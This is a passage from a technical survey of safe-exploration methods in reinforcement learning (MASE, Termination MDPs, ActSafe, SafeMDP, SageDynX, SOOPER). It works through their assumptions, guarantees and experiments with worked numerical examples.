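*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) requires the cost to stay within a limit $b_h$ at every step $h$ of every run. Its method, MASE (Meta-Algorithm for Safe Exploration), assumes an emergency stop that returns the agent safely to its starting state from anywhere. The cost function is unknown, but the agent has an estimate of it with an error margin $\Gamma(s,a)$. The agent may take an action only if the estimate plus the margin is within the limit. If it reaches a state $s'$ where no action passes this test, it uses the emergency stop before it can break the limit.

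The penalty goes to the action that led the agent into $s'$, in place of that action's ordinary reward:

$$-\frac{w}{\min_a \Gamma(s',a)}$$

where $w$ is a positive constant. Suppose $w = 1$, the limit is 0.3 and only one action is available in $s'$. Early in training the agent estimates its cost as 0.2 with a margin of 0.5. It has to stop, but the penalty is only 2. With more data, it may find that the cost is 0.2 with a margin of 0.05, so the action passes the test and no stop is necessary. Or it may find that the cost is 0.4 with the same margin, and then the penalty rises to 20. Wachi and colleagues rewrite the stored experience as the margins shrink, so a false alarm early in training does not deter the agent forever.

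A constant penalty of 20 would have made the agent too cautious from the beginning. A mild penalty is acceptable because the emergency stop, not the penalty, prevents violations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error margins hold and the agent stays within the limit even if it has no incentive to avoid the stop. Without that incentive, it would trigger more stops than necessary, and someone would have to bring the robot back each time. In an early terminated MDP and in SMBPO, the penalty is the only protection, so a penalty that is too mild leads to violations.

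The assumption about the emergency stop is strong, because a robot already sliding towards the edge of a dock may be unable to stop. Wachi and colleagues consider the assumption natural where people can step in, but concede that human intervention can be expensive in hazardous places. There, the agent would have to learn its own policy for returning to the start, which they leave to future work. To begin exploring, the agent also needs at least one action that passes the test in its starting state.

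MASE can enforce a budget for a whole run if $b_h$ is the remaining budget. Wachi and colleagues update $b_h$ with the same formula as Sootla and colleagues. MASE does not cover limits on expected cost.

### When someone else ends the episode

A passenger in a self-driving car may put up with one sharp turn but take the wheel after the third, without ever saying what was wrong. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this as a Termination MDP. Each action has a cost that the agent never observes, and an outside observer adds these costs up. At step $h$ the observer ends the episode with probability

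$$\rho\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t(s_t,a_t) - b\Big), \qquad \rho(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $b$ measures the observer's patience. With $b = 3$, the probability of a stop is about 5% per step for a driver with a clean record. After one mistake with a cost of 1 it is 12%, and after three it is 50%. The higher probability applies at every later step too, so a mistake early in the trip does more damage than the same mistake near the end.

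The agent receives no reward after the stop. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, it has no reason to seek the stop, and an interruption loses it exactly the reward it would have received in the rest of the episode. An agent that knew the costs could plan by including the accumulated cost in the state. The probability of continuing would act as a discount factor that falls with each mistake.

The agent learns the costs by finding the values that best explain when the observer did and did not intervene. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error for each action in a given state and step shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. Learning is slow if the observer is almost certain to intervene or almost certain not to, because one more mistake then hardly changes the probability of an intervention. If the lowest probability of an intervention is 0.7%, the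 error bound is about six times as wide as when the probability stays near one half.

The algorithm for the Termination MDP is optimistic about costs. It subtracts a margin from each estimated cost, so the agent tries actions that may annoy the passenger and learns from the reaction. Its cumulative regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Safe exploration normally requires pessimism about costs, but the Termination MDP has no safety budget, and an interruption reduces only the agent's reward. The method relies on the observer to step in before anything worse happens.

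Tennenholtz and colleagues tested a neural-network version on four small arcade games and two versions of a driving game, one of which used a model of when people had chosen to intervene. Adding a fixed penalty for each interruption raised the average reward in only one of the six tasks and lowered it in the other five, including Breakout, where it fell from 8.2 to 5.1. Results varied widely across the five runs per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They are at least consistent with the aisle example, in which a terminal reward far below the true value of what follows made the robot too cautious. Zero is the correct terminal reward in a Termination MDP because the agent receives no reward after the stop.

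## Learning the dynamics first: ActSafe, and exploration without resets

An agent can also put off pursuing reward until it knows its environment well. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) does this with an explore-then-exploit algorithm, ActSafe. The algorithm spends its first episodes only on reducing its uncertainty about the dynamics, then looks for the policy with the highest reward. It keeps to a safety budget throughout. Every planned episode runs for the full $T$ steps, without discounting, and the next one begins in the starting state again.

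### How the set of safe policies grows

ActSafe learns the unknown dynamics $f$ with a Gaussian process, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent knows the reward and cost functions from the start. The theory makes three further assumptions:

- Similar actions have similar effects. Changing an action by a distance $\Delta$ moves the average next state by at most $L_f\Delta$ and changes the immediate cost by at most $L_c\Delta$.
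- The function $f$ is smooth enough for the Gaussian process to model it. Formally, $f$ has a bounded norm in the function space that belongs to the process's kernel, which makes the model calibrated.
- The agent starts with at least one policy that meets the budget, perhaps from a simulator or from demonstrations.

Let $P_n(\pi)$ be the highest expected cost of policy $\pi$ under any plausible model after $n$ episodes. A new policy $\pi$ joins the safe set if some policy $\pi'$ that is already in it satisfies

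$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$$

where $D$ limits how much more the new policy can cost than the old one. With $\Delta_t$ for the distance between the actions that the two policies choose in state $s_t$,

$$D(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\min\{L_c\Delta_t,\,2c_{\max}\} + T c_{\max}\min\Big\{\frac{L_f\Delta_t}{\sigma},\,1\Big\}\Big)$$

The first term covers the cost of the changed action. The second covers the action's effect on later costs, which total at most $Tc_{\max}$. This second term comes from the Gaussian lemma of Kakade and colleagues. The performance difference lemma sums both terms over the episode.

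Suppose the budget is 0.5 and a safe policy has a pessimistic cost of 0.45. Only policies within a distance of 0.05 can then join. If more data bring the pessimistic cost down to 0.20, policies within 0.30 can join. ActSafe therefore collects data along the trajectories of policies that it already considers safe, and it picks the policy that promises to pass through the most uncertain states and actions:

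$$(\pi_n, f_n) = \arg\max_{\pi \text{ safe},\ \tilde f \text{ plausible}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tilde f}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\|\Big)$$

ActSafe uses a pessimistic estimate of cost here, but an optimistic estimate of how much it will learn. When exploration ends, it returns the safe policy with the highest worst-case reward across all plausible models.

Expansion can be very slow. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, the highest cost per step is 1, $L_f = L_c = 1$ and the noise is 0.1. With 0.30 of the budget to spare, the rule lets the new policy's actions differ from the old one's by only about three millionths. Changing the actions by 0.1 would take about 33,000 rounds of expansion, even if the spare budget never shrank. The rule also averages over the states that $\pi'$ visits in the true process, which the agent does not know, so a usable version would have to take the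 worst case over the plausible models. The ActSafe paper concedes that the rule is hard to evaluate in continuous spaces and uses a simpler one in its experiments.

### How much a number of observations can teach

The number of episodes that ActSafe needs depends on how much each observation reveals about other states and actions. Maximal information gain, $\gamma_N$, is the most that any $N$ observations can teach the agent about the dynamics. For a single coordinate of the state it is

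$$\gamma_N = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_N}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(1 + \frac{\sigma_{i-1}(x_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is the state and action of the $i$th observation and $\sigma_{i-1}(x_i)$ is the model's uncertainty there just before it. An observation adds little if the model was already nearly certain.

Let the noise and the initial uncertainty both be 1. If the dynamics had only one unknown value, $N$ observations of it would yield an information gain of $\frac12\log(N+1)$, which is 2.3 for 100 observations and only 4.6 for 10,000. If every state and action had its own unrelated value, each observation of a new one would add 0.35, for totals of 35 and 3,466. The gain for smooth functions lies in between. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) point out in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* that a function that can change rapidly has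 a larger information gain and takes more measurements to learn.

A slowly growing $\gamma_N$ limits how long the agent can stay uncertain. If the uncertainty is at least 0.1 at each of $N$ observations, each observation adds at least 0.005 to the total. With only one unknown value, the total cannot exceed $\frac12\log(N+1)$, so $N$ is at most 651, though the true maximum is 100. With unrelated values, the total can grow by 0.35 per observation, so this argument gives no limit.

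ActSafe's proof applies the same idea to whole episodes. The agent always chooses the trajectory that looks most uncertain, and its uncertainty never grows, so the highest uncertainty left after $N$ episodes cannot exceed the average uncertainty over those episodes. That average falls in proportion to $\beta_N\sqrt{\gamma_N/N}$. The factor $\beta_N$ appears because the agent plans optimistically and may end up somewhere less informative than it expected. Converting uncertainty into an error in cost or reward multiplies the bound by another $\beta_N$, so getting the error below $\varepsilon$ takes $\beta_N^4\gamma_N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to constants.

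### What the theorem promises

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that ActSafe runs keeps its expected cost within the budget. The theorem also gives a number of episodes $n^*$ after which the returned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best *reachable* policy. A policy is reachable if the agent could certify it in $H$ rounds of expansion while keeping a margin of $\varepsilon$ for error. The number $n^*$ is the smallest that satisfies

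$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4} \ge \frac{(H+1)\,T^6C^4}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{m\,\sigma_0^2}{\log(1+\sigma_0^2/\sigma^2)}, \qquad C = \frac{(1+\sqrt m)\max\{c_{\max},R_{\max},\sigma_0\}}{\sigma}$$

Here $m$ is again the number of state coordinates and $\sigma_0$ is the initial uncertainty. The factor $H+1$ stands for $H$ rounds of expansion and one more to learn the rewards of the policies in the final set. (The published statement leaves out the division by $\sigma$ in $C$, but the proof uses it.)

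Such an $n^*$ exists only if $\gamma_n\beta_n^4$ grows more slowly than $n$. In the usual confidence bounds, $\beta_n$ grows like the square root of $\gamma_n$, so $\gamma_n$ must grow more slowly than the cube root of $n$. Even then, $n^*$ can be enormous. With $T = 100$, four state coordinates, noise of 0.1, all other quantities equal to 1 and $\varepsilon = 1$, which is 1% of the highest possible reward, the right side is about $7\times10^{17}$ for each of the $H+1$ rounds. The theorem guarantees that a finite number of episodes is enough, but that number may be too large for any real robot to complete.

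This bounds simple regret, since it covers only the policy that ActSafe returns. The agent ignores reward while exploring, so each of the first $n^*$ episodes may lose as much as $TR_{\max}$. An owner could still limit cumulative regret by choosing $\varepsilon$ in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$, where $N$ is the total number of episodes, but would have to fix $N$ before training. If $\gamma$ and $\beta$ grow slowly, exploration then takes roughly $N^{2/3}$ episodes, and the remaining episodes lose at most about $N^{2/3}$ in total. The average loss per episode, relative to the best reachable policy, would therefore tend to zero as $N$ grows. DOPE in finite models and SOOPER in continuous ones avoid a separate exploration phase by pursuing reward while they learn.

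### Experiments with Gaussian processes

As and colleagues first test ActSafe with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a sliding cart. The pendulum incurs a cost when its angular speed exceeds 6, with a budget of zero. The cart incurs a cost when it moves more than 0.5 from the centre, with a budget of 0.75. Each algorithm explores for ten episodes and then uses its model to plan the swing-up.

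ActSafe incurred no cost during exploration on either task. A version that planned with only the best guess of the dynamics did incur costs, as did OPAX, an earlier algorithm by Sukhija's group that looks for informative trajectories without a safety constraint. Because of its pessimism, ActSafe earned less reward than either of them in the final swing-up.

Even the experiments on these small tasks depart from the theory. The planner checks a finite sample of simulated trajectories instead of every plausible model. The pendulum task also has a cost budget of zero, but Gaussian noise always leaves some chance of exceeding the speed limit. Every policy therefore has a positive expected cost, so the initial safe policy that the theorem requires cannot exist. Removing the noise would not help, because the bounds would then divide by zero.

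### Experiments with camera images

For larger tasks, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks that each learn to predict what the robot's camera will see, and it measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. As and colleagues test this version on Safety-Gym, a simulated benchmark in which a simple robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25. Training lasts 5 million steps, and during the first 200,000 the robot collects data without any safety requirement. All the algorithms in the comparison get the same warm-up.

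Two of the baselines, LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag, also learn a model of the environment, while the third, CPO, improves its policy directly from experience. Over ten runs per task, ActSafe violated the constraint far less than the baselines and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. The results are averages over runs, and each cost estimate is an average over 50 episodes, so a single episode's cost can exceed 25 even where the curve stays below it. The pattern was similar on a four-legged robot, though the researchers left out the box-pushing task, which none of the baselines could do.

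They also made the three tasks harder by giving reward only near the goal. ActSafe then earned much more than a greedy version that ignored uncertainty, and it exceeded the budget only once, in the goal-reaching task. A further test, with a budget of 100 per episode and a penalty for large actions, used a cart-pole task from RWRL, a benchmark that imitates difficulties of real-world systems. Neither random exploration nor the greedy version learned anything useful. An agent that added a bonus for uncertainty to its reward learned the task, but less well than ActSafe.

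On the same cart-pole task, the safety constraint made exploration faster. ActSafe succeeded after 1 million exploration steps, while OPAX failed after 1 million and succeeded after 1.25 million. The ActSafe paper suggests that OPAX spent time on unsafe states that the task did not need. A constraint may not speed up exploration when the best policy lies close to the edge of what is safe.

Two further tests show which parts of the method prevent violations. ActSafe improves its policy with a log-barrier method, whose penalty rises steeply as the estimated cost approaches the budget. With a Lagrangian method instead, the robot broke the constraint during training. In the second test, the researchers trained a robot for 300,000 steps in one simulation, then changed its motor gearing or the damping of the floor. Without both the barrier and pessimism, the robot did not always remain safe after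 the change. In a demonstration with a simulated humanoid walking between poles, ActSafe had far fewer violations than OPAX.

### What the deep-network version gives up

The version for camera images has no proof of calibration. A group of neural networks can make similar predictions that are all wrong, especially in situations unlike their training data. The researchers tune the weight on disagreement in the pessimistic cost, so the estimate may fall below the true cost. The warm-up replaces the initial safe policy, so the agent may do harm for 200 episodes before the safety requirement begins. The log-barrier method is guaranteed to keep every intermediate policy within the constraint only if its estimates are unbiased, and a learned model does not provide unbiased estimates.

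The practical version also changes the safe set. It accepts any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the budget, however different that policy is from earlier ones. The new set need not be a subset of the original, although ActSafe describes it as one. For example, standing still may cost nothing under every plausible model but differ too much from the initial policies to pass the original test. The simpler test remains safe if the model is calibrated. But when data are scarce, even a policy known to be safe may fail it, so the agent may start with no policy it is allowed to use. The theorem's account of how the safe set expands also no longer applies.

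In the reward phase, the practical version chooses the policy with the highest reward under the most favourable plausible model, whereas the theorem uses the least favourable one. The agent keeps updating its model in this phase, so it can correct an overestimate.

### What happens after the last step

ActSafe counts cost only until step $T$, when the robot is reset to where it started. Resetting takes one command in a simulator, but in a warehouse someone has to fetch the robot.

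Suppose the robot starts at rest 13 metres from the edge of a dock. At each step it can keep its speed the same, or raise or lower it by one metre per step. It earns a reward of 1 for each metre it covers and incurs a cost of 1 if it goes over the edge. If episodes last four steps, the best policy covers 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres and earns 10. This policy meets any cost budget, because the robot is still 3 metres from the edge when the episode ends. But from that speed the robot needs another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres to stop, so it goes over the edge after every episode unless someone catches it. If it had to be able to stop before the edge, it would cover 1, 2, 3 and 3 metres, earn 9, and come to rest one metre from the edge after the episode ends.

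The episodic method assumes that the catch always works and has zero cost. A stopped MDP could remove this assumption by assigning a terminal cost of 1 to every state from which the robot can no longer brake in time. The robot would then avoid this cost by slowing down before the fourth step.

### Keeping a way home

Classical exploration algorithms assume that the process is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Under this assumption, every mistake is reversible. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that few physical systems are ergodic. For example, a helicopter cannot recover on its own from a crash. They instead require that the agent be able to return home with at least a chosen probability, wherever it is when its operator recalls it.

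Let $\tau$ be the random time of the recall, and let $h^{\pi_r}(s)$ be the probability of getting home from state $s$ under a return policy $\pi_r$. An exploration policy is safe at level $\ell$ if there is a return policy with

$$\mathbb{E}\big(h^{\pi_r}(s_\tau)\big) \ge \ell$$

The average is over both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics. This is a constraint on the value of a stopped process, where the recall is the stopping rule and the probability of getting home is the terminal reward.

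The same return policy must work under all the dynamics that the agent considers possible. For example, suppose a robot is in a basement with two lifts, one that works and one that traps whoever enters it, and the robot doesn't know which is which. There is a way home whichever lift works, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Planning with average transition probabilities can also make a dangerous trip look safe. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the ramp out of a loading pit is always passable and a 20% chance that it never is. The average model treats each attempt as a new draw with an 80% chance of success, so it predicts that a robot that keeps trying will almost certainly get out, when its real chance is 80%.

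Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can always do it quickly. The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a decision process. Each clause of the puzzle has three statements about true-or-false variables, and a solution makes at least one statement in every clause true. In the decision process, each statement is a room whose exit opens only if the statement is true. To get home, the robot must pass through one room per clause without knowing the values of the variables. It has some chance of success exactly when it can choose statements that don't contradict one another, which is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

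For a puzzle with $k$ variables, that chance may be as small as $2^{-k}$, so the construction directly covers only very low safety levels. It extends to higher levels if, say, every exit is open with probability 0.98 and the robot faces the puzzle only in the remaining cases. It is then hard to decide whether the robot's chance of getting home is slightly above 0.98.

To plan in practice, Moldovan and Abbeel use the average model but subtract a correction for uncertainty at each step. If a move works with probability $p$, as on the ramp, the correction is $2p(1-p)$. The estimated chance $v$ of leaving the pit then satisfies

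$$v = p + (1-p)\,v - 2p(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = 2p - 1$$

For $p = 0.8$, the estimate is 0.6 instead of the true 0.8 because the method doubles the probability of failure, as it did in one of the paper's examples. Halving the correction would give exactly 0.8. The agent first solves for the best return policy in this way. It then solves a constrained MDP for exploration, using a linear programme over occupation measures like Horiguchi's.

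The method was tested on a height map of 2 square kilometres of Mars, where a simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Each explorer had 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in the map's uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The explorer without a requirement learned least because it soon drove into a crater it could not leave. Planning with the average model alone did as badly, even at a level of 0.98. These results come from single simulated trips, but the safe explorer also covered more ground than the unsafe ones in many randomly generated grid worlds. The agent replans after every step and treats its current position as the new home, so a level of 0.98 applies to each plan separately, not to the whole trip back to the landing site.

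### Mapping the safe states

Turchetta and colleagues make the problem easier by assuming that the agent knows where each action leads and that nothing is random. It does not know which states are safe. Each state has a safety value, which must not fall below a threshold, and the agent can measure this value only where it stands. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to its safe set only if the state passes three tests:

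- Its safety value must be above the threshold with high confidence. If a known state is at least 3 above the threshold and the value changes by at most 2 per metre, every state within 1.5 metres passes.
- The agent must be able to reach it in one step from the current safe set.
- There must be a way back to the current safe set through states that also pass the safety test.

A dry, level pit at the bottom of a steep ramp passes the first two tests and fails the third. The agent looks for states in the safe set where a favourable measurement would let it add new states to the set. It drives to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and repeats the tests.

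With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never visits an unsafe state and finds every state it can safely reach and certify to within accuracy $\varepsilon$. To find them all, it needs enough measurements $t$ that $t/(\beta_t\gamma_t)$ is at least a constant times the number of safely reachable states divided by $\varepsilon^2$. The maximal information gain $\gamma_t$ has the same role as in ActSafe, but here it measures how much the agent can learn about safety, not about the dynamics.

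Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover in a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a crater and a hill. After 525 measurements, it had explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. A version that did not check whether the rover could return soon got stuck. Another ignored the safety values, crossed the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe action. A third considered both safety and return but did not look for states that would enlarge the safe set, so it stayed safe but explored little of the area.

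The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 2 in the experiment, which made the confidence bands much narrower than the theorem requires. For 525 measurements and $\delta = 0.05$, their formula gives a $\beta_t$ of at least 238,000, even if the information gain were only 1. They chose 2 to make each step safe with high probability, without a guarantee for all steps together.

### Learning unknown dynamics in a single run

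A robot with unknown dynamics and no way to restart cannot simply drive to an informative state, because it does not know exactly where its actions will take it. In *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) start the robot in a known safe region, with a controller that can keep it there indefinitely. Each plan must obey every constraint and end in the safe region under all plausible models. Under at least one of them, it must also pass through a state where the uncertainty is above a threshold. The robot learns from that state if it gets there. Otherwise, that model was wrong somewhere along the way, and the robot learns from the deviation.

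The threshold has to be high enough that one of these two things happens. Suppose the model is accurate to within $\varepsilon_c$ along the path and the noise never exceeds $\bar w$. If the controlled system multiplies a difference in position by at most $L$ per step, the true path can differ from the planned one after $h$ steps by at most

$$(\varepsilon_c + \bar w)(1 + L + \dots + L^{h-1})$$

A larger deviation proves that the model was less accurate than $\varepsilon_c$ at some point. With a model error and noise of 1 millimetre each and a plan of 50 steps, the threshold is 2 centimetres for $L = 0.9$, 10 centimetres for $L = 1$ and 2.3 metres for $L = 1.1$. In an unstable system, the threshold and the smallest tolerance that the method can guarantee both grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Prajapat and colleagues contrast this with the bounds of Kakade and colleagues, which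 grow only polynomially but rest on different assumptions, including Gaussian noise.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot obeys its constraints at every moment, and exploration ends after a finite number of plans, which again depends on the information gain. By then, the robot can certify every safe policy that keeps a given margin and connects to its initial policies through other safe ones. This safety guarantee is stricter than ActSafe's, which limits only the expected cost of an episode. It also requires more at the start, because the robot must be able to steer between any two states in the safe region within a fixed time under every plausible model. Within this region, the method therefore assumes the ergodicity that Moldovan and Abbeel found unrealistic for a whole environment.

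To avoid wasting time on exploration that doesn't matter for the task, a second algorithm, SageDynX, has the robot gather data relevant to the task and replan as soon as it has new measurements. The robot stops exploring when the best reward it might achieve is close to the best it can guarantee. It always keeps a safe path back to the safe region but rarely has to take it. The proof also assumes that the robot already knows the dynamics inside the safe region accurately, and the reward guarantee covers only a finite planning horizon.

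Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulation on a drone following a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances and a car following a line around a race track. They compared it with a controller that never learned and with one that explored first and switched to the task after 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car. Over ten runs of each task, SageDynX's cumulative regret, measured against a controller that knew the true dynamics, was about a tenth of either alternative's. The explore-first controller built up most of its regret before the switch. Computing a plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time control, but the planner checked only a finite sample of the plausible models.

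## SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

SOOPER starts from a safe prior policy, a cautious policy that is available before learning. This policy takes over from the learned one when the discounted cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come reaches the safety budget. Planned episodes end at the same point and pay a pessimistic estimate of the prior's return. The theorems of Wendl and colleagues limit expected cost throughout learning and bound cumulative regret, but they assume that the learned model is calibrated. The experiments use neural networks, which are not guaranteed to be calibrated but can model a walking humanoid or a stream of camera images.

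### How the practical version learns

After each round of data collection, the agent trains an ensemble of neural networks on all its recorded data. The networks predict the next state, the reward and the cost, and the standard deviation of their predictions serves as the uncertainty $\sigma_n$. The agent then simulates episodes in this learned model and ends each one where the safe prior policy would take over. It uses the simulated data to update an actor network, which chooses actions, and critic networks, which estimate future reward and cost, a fixed number of times. This procedure comes from an earlier algorithm, MBPO (Model-Based Policy Optimization). SOOPER mainly adds the stops, the terminal reward and a bonus for uncertainty.

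In an appendix, Wendl and colleagues extend the proofs to the case where the reward and cost are learned. They add an error margin to each prediction, which makes the reward optimistic and the cost pessimistic. If these margins are calibrated too, the safety guarantee and a bound on cumulative regret still hold.

The practical version does drop other conditions of the theory. It doesn't guarantee calibration, though Wendl and colleagues found the ensemble's uncertainty estimates reliable in practice. The regret proof requires the policy that maximises the planning objective, which a fixed number of updates may not find. The theorem also requires a prior that is safe under every plausible model, whereas the experiments use priors trained in a simulator or on recorded data.

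The weight on uncertainty in the cost forecast, $\lambda_{\text{pessimism}}$, becomes a setting to tune. The theoretical weight has the same form as $\lambda_n$ in the value difference bound, and $\lambda_n$ was 5,940 in the earlier example. With that weight, a discounted uncertainty sum of 0.0042 would use up a budget of 25, so the prior would be in control almost all the time.

### Five tasks with the wrong dynamics

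In the main comparison, the agent trained its prior in one simulator and continued learning in another with different physics. For four tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior with SPiDR, which randomly varies the simulator's physics, and the agent could not observe the varied quantities. For the simulated race car, the first simulator left out how the tyres interact with the ground.

The last column of the table gives the approximate range, across all the methods compared, of final reward divided by the prior's reward.

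| Task | What incurs a cost | Difference in physics | Final reward relative to prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2: drive to a goal | Hazard zones and vases | Motor gearing | 2 to 4 |
| RaceCar: drive to a goal | Hitting obstacles, leaving the arena | Tyre forces | 1.5 to 1.65 |
| CartpoleSwingup: swing up a pole | Cart position outside limits | Pole length, motor gearing | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| HumanoidWalk | Joint positions outside limits | Friction, joint gearing | 0.9 to 1.0 |
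| WalkerWalk: two-legged robot | Joint speeds above limits | Torso length, motor gearing | 1.3 to 1.4 |

The three baselines, SAILR, CRPO and Primal-Dual, started from the same prior as SOOPER. CRPO raises reward while the estimated cost is within the limit and lowers cost when it is not. Primal-Dual uses the multiplier method for constrained MDPs. Neither CRPO nor Primal-Dual guarantees safety during learning, but they are the methods a practitioner would typically use to fine-tune an existing policy.

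SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, over five random seeds per task. It earned about as much reward as the baselines that also stayed within the budget, or more. The largest overruns by other methods were roughly 50 on PointGoal2, 100 on the cartpole and 200 on the humanoid. The humanoid results are weak evidence of learning because no method clearly improved on the prior in that task.

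Wendl and colleagues also compared SOOPER with a log-barrier method like ActSafe's, but not with ActSafe itself. The experiments therefore do not measure how much reward SOOPER gains by avoiding a separate exploration phase.

### Starting from images or recorded data

In a second cartpole experiment, the agent saw only three consecutive 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images, enough to show both where the pole is and how it is moving. Wendl and colleagues first trained a policy under altered physics with DrQ, a method for learning from images. They kept the part of the policy's network that compresses images into a short list of numbers, and SOOPER's model learned to predict those numbers instead of pixels.

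Training ran for about 500 iterations. Wendl and colleagues report that only SOOPER satisfied the constraint throughout, while costs among the other methods reached about 400. They describe SOOPER's final reward as near-optimal. The theory assumes that the agent observes the full state, so it does not cover this setting.

In another experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior on recorded data instead of in a simulator. They collected 2 million transitions from PointGoal1, a Safety-Gym task, and trained on them without further interaction. They used MOPO, which penalises a policy for entering situations that the data do not cover, and added a multiplier for the cost constraint. During about 200 iterations of online learning, SOOPER stayed within the budget and outperformed all the baselines. Rewards in the comparison ranged from about 10 to 20. The budget applies only to online learning,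 so it does not count any harm done while collecting the original data.

### The race car

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that receives commands 60 times a second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. The steering commands and motion-capture measurements arrive with a delay. The prior came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and SOOPER continued training on the real car.

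After about 100 iterations, the car earned roughly twice the prior's reward, averaged over five seeds, and satisfied the constraint throughout. Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with CRPO, which they describe as unsafe on this task.

The formulas for reward and cost help to interpret this result. If $D_t$ is the distance to the goal, the car earns

$$D_{t-1} - D_t + \mathbf{1}(D_t \le 0.3)$$

at each step, minus small penalties for large or abrupt commands. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Over an episode, the differences in distance add up to at most the starting distance. The bonus of 1 recurs at every step near the goal, so a high return mostly reflects time spent there. A car can double its reward by arriving sooner and staying.

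The car incurs a cost equal to its kinetic energy at each step it spends inside a tyre's radius, so halving its speed cuts this cost to a quarter. Each step outside the arena incurs a cost of 1. The car can occasionally touch a tyre and still satisfy the constraint, as long as its average cost stays within the budget.

Wendl and colleagues repeated the test with a prior trained on 25,000 transitions recorded from the real car. They describe this as roughly ten minutes of data, but at 60 steps a second it is about seven. SOOPER again improved on the prior and stayed within the budget over five seeds.

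### What "safe throughout learning" measures

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues generally estimate a policy's cost by averaging over 128 trajectories. They call a method safe if the highest such average during training stays within the budget. An average is the right comparison for SOOPER's guarantee on expected cost, but individual trajectories can have much higher costs than the average.

Suppose the budget is 25. If 120 runs cost 5 each and the other eight cost 245 each, almost ten times the budget, the average is 20 and the policy counts as safe. The standard error of this average is about 5, so the expected cost could be above 25. Averaging over seeds, as in the race-car plots, also hides extreme runs.

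The experiments also measure total cost without discounting, whereas the theorem bounds discounted cost. A robot that incurs a cost of 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps has a total cost of 100, but a discounted cost of about 10 at a discount factor of 0.99. For the same budget, the experimental test is therefore stricter, and the theorem does not guarantee that SOOPER will pass it.

The averages are relevant to the problem with the wet and dry bays, where a rule that adds realised cost to a forecast exceeded the budget on average. Such an excess would show up in an average over 128 runs, and none did on these tasks. This does not show the rule is sound in general, because a pessimistic forecast leaves some of the budget unused, which can absorb the excess.

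### Changing one part at a time

Wendl and colleagues varied the weight on pessimism on the cartpole. With larger weights, the agent met the constraint consistently and gave up little reward. Smaller weights allowed higher reward but made constraint satisfaction less robust. Tuning the weight on a real robot is risky because the owner may discover that it is too low only after the robot has violated the constraint.

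Another cartpole experiment varied the weight on SOOPER's bonus for uncertainty, which encourages both exploration and expansion. With a small weight, the agent explored too little and failed to enlarge its safe set, while with a large weight it spent too many episodes on uncertain but unrewarding behaviour. Average regret was lowest at an intermediate weight, and the choice of weight mattered less as training went on. These results cover only one task.

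Another test removed the stops from the simulated episodes on the cartpole and the race car. The prior could still take over in the real process, but the planner received no signal when that happened. Costs stayed high in this version, whereas they fell when the stops were included. The full version of SOOPER also used its prior less often as training went on.

This test removes the stop and its terminal reward together, so it does not show whether the size of the terminal reward matters. Replacing SOOPER's pessimistic estimate of the prior's return with zero or a fixed penalty would separate the two effects, but the appendix does not include that ablation. The best evidence on this point comes from Tennenholtz and colleagues, whose agents usually did worse with an added penalty for interruptions.

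The prior also serves as a starting point for the learned policy, a use the theorems do not cover. Wendl and colleagues halved the goal radius in PointGoal1 from 0.3 to 0.15 and gave SOOPER a prior trained on the larger goal. SOOPER learned the harder task when it started from this prior, but failed to converge within 200 episodes when it learned a policy from scratch and used the prior only as a fallback. SAILR, which started from the same policy but used a hand-written braking routine as its backup, stayed safe and learned more slowly. Much of SOOPER's speed in practice therefore seems to come from starting with a competent policy.

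SOOPER does not need a particular prior, however. On PointGoal2, it reached similar final performance from three priors with different degrees of caution and stayed within the budget each time.

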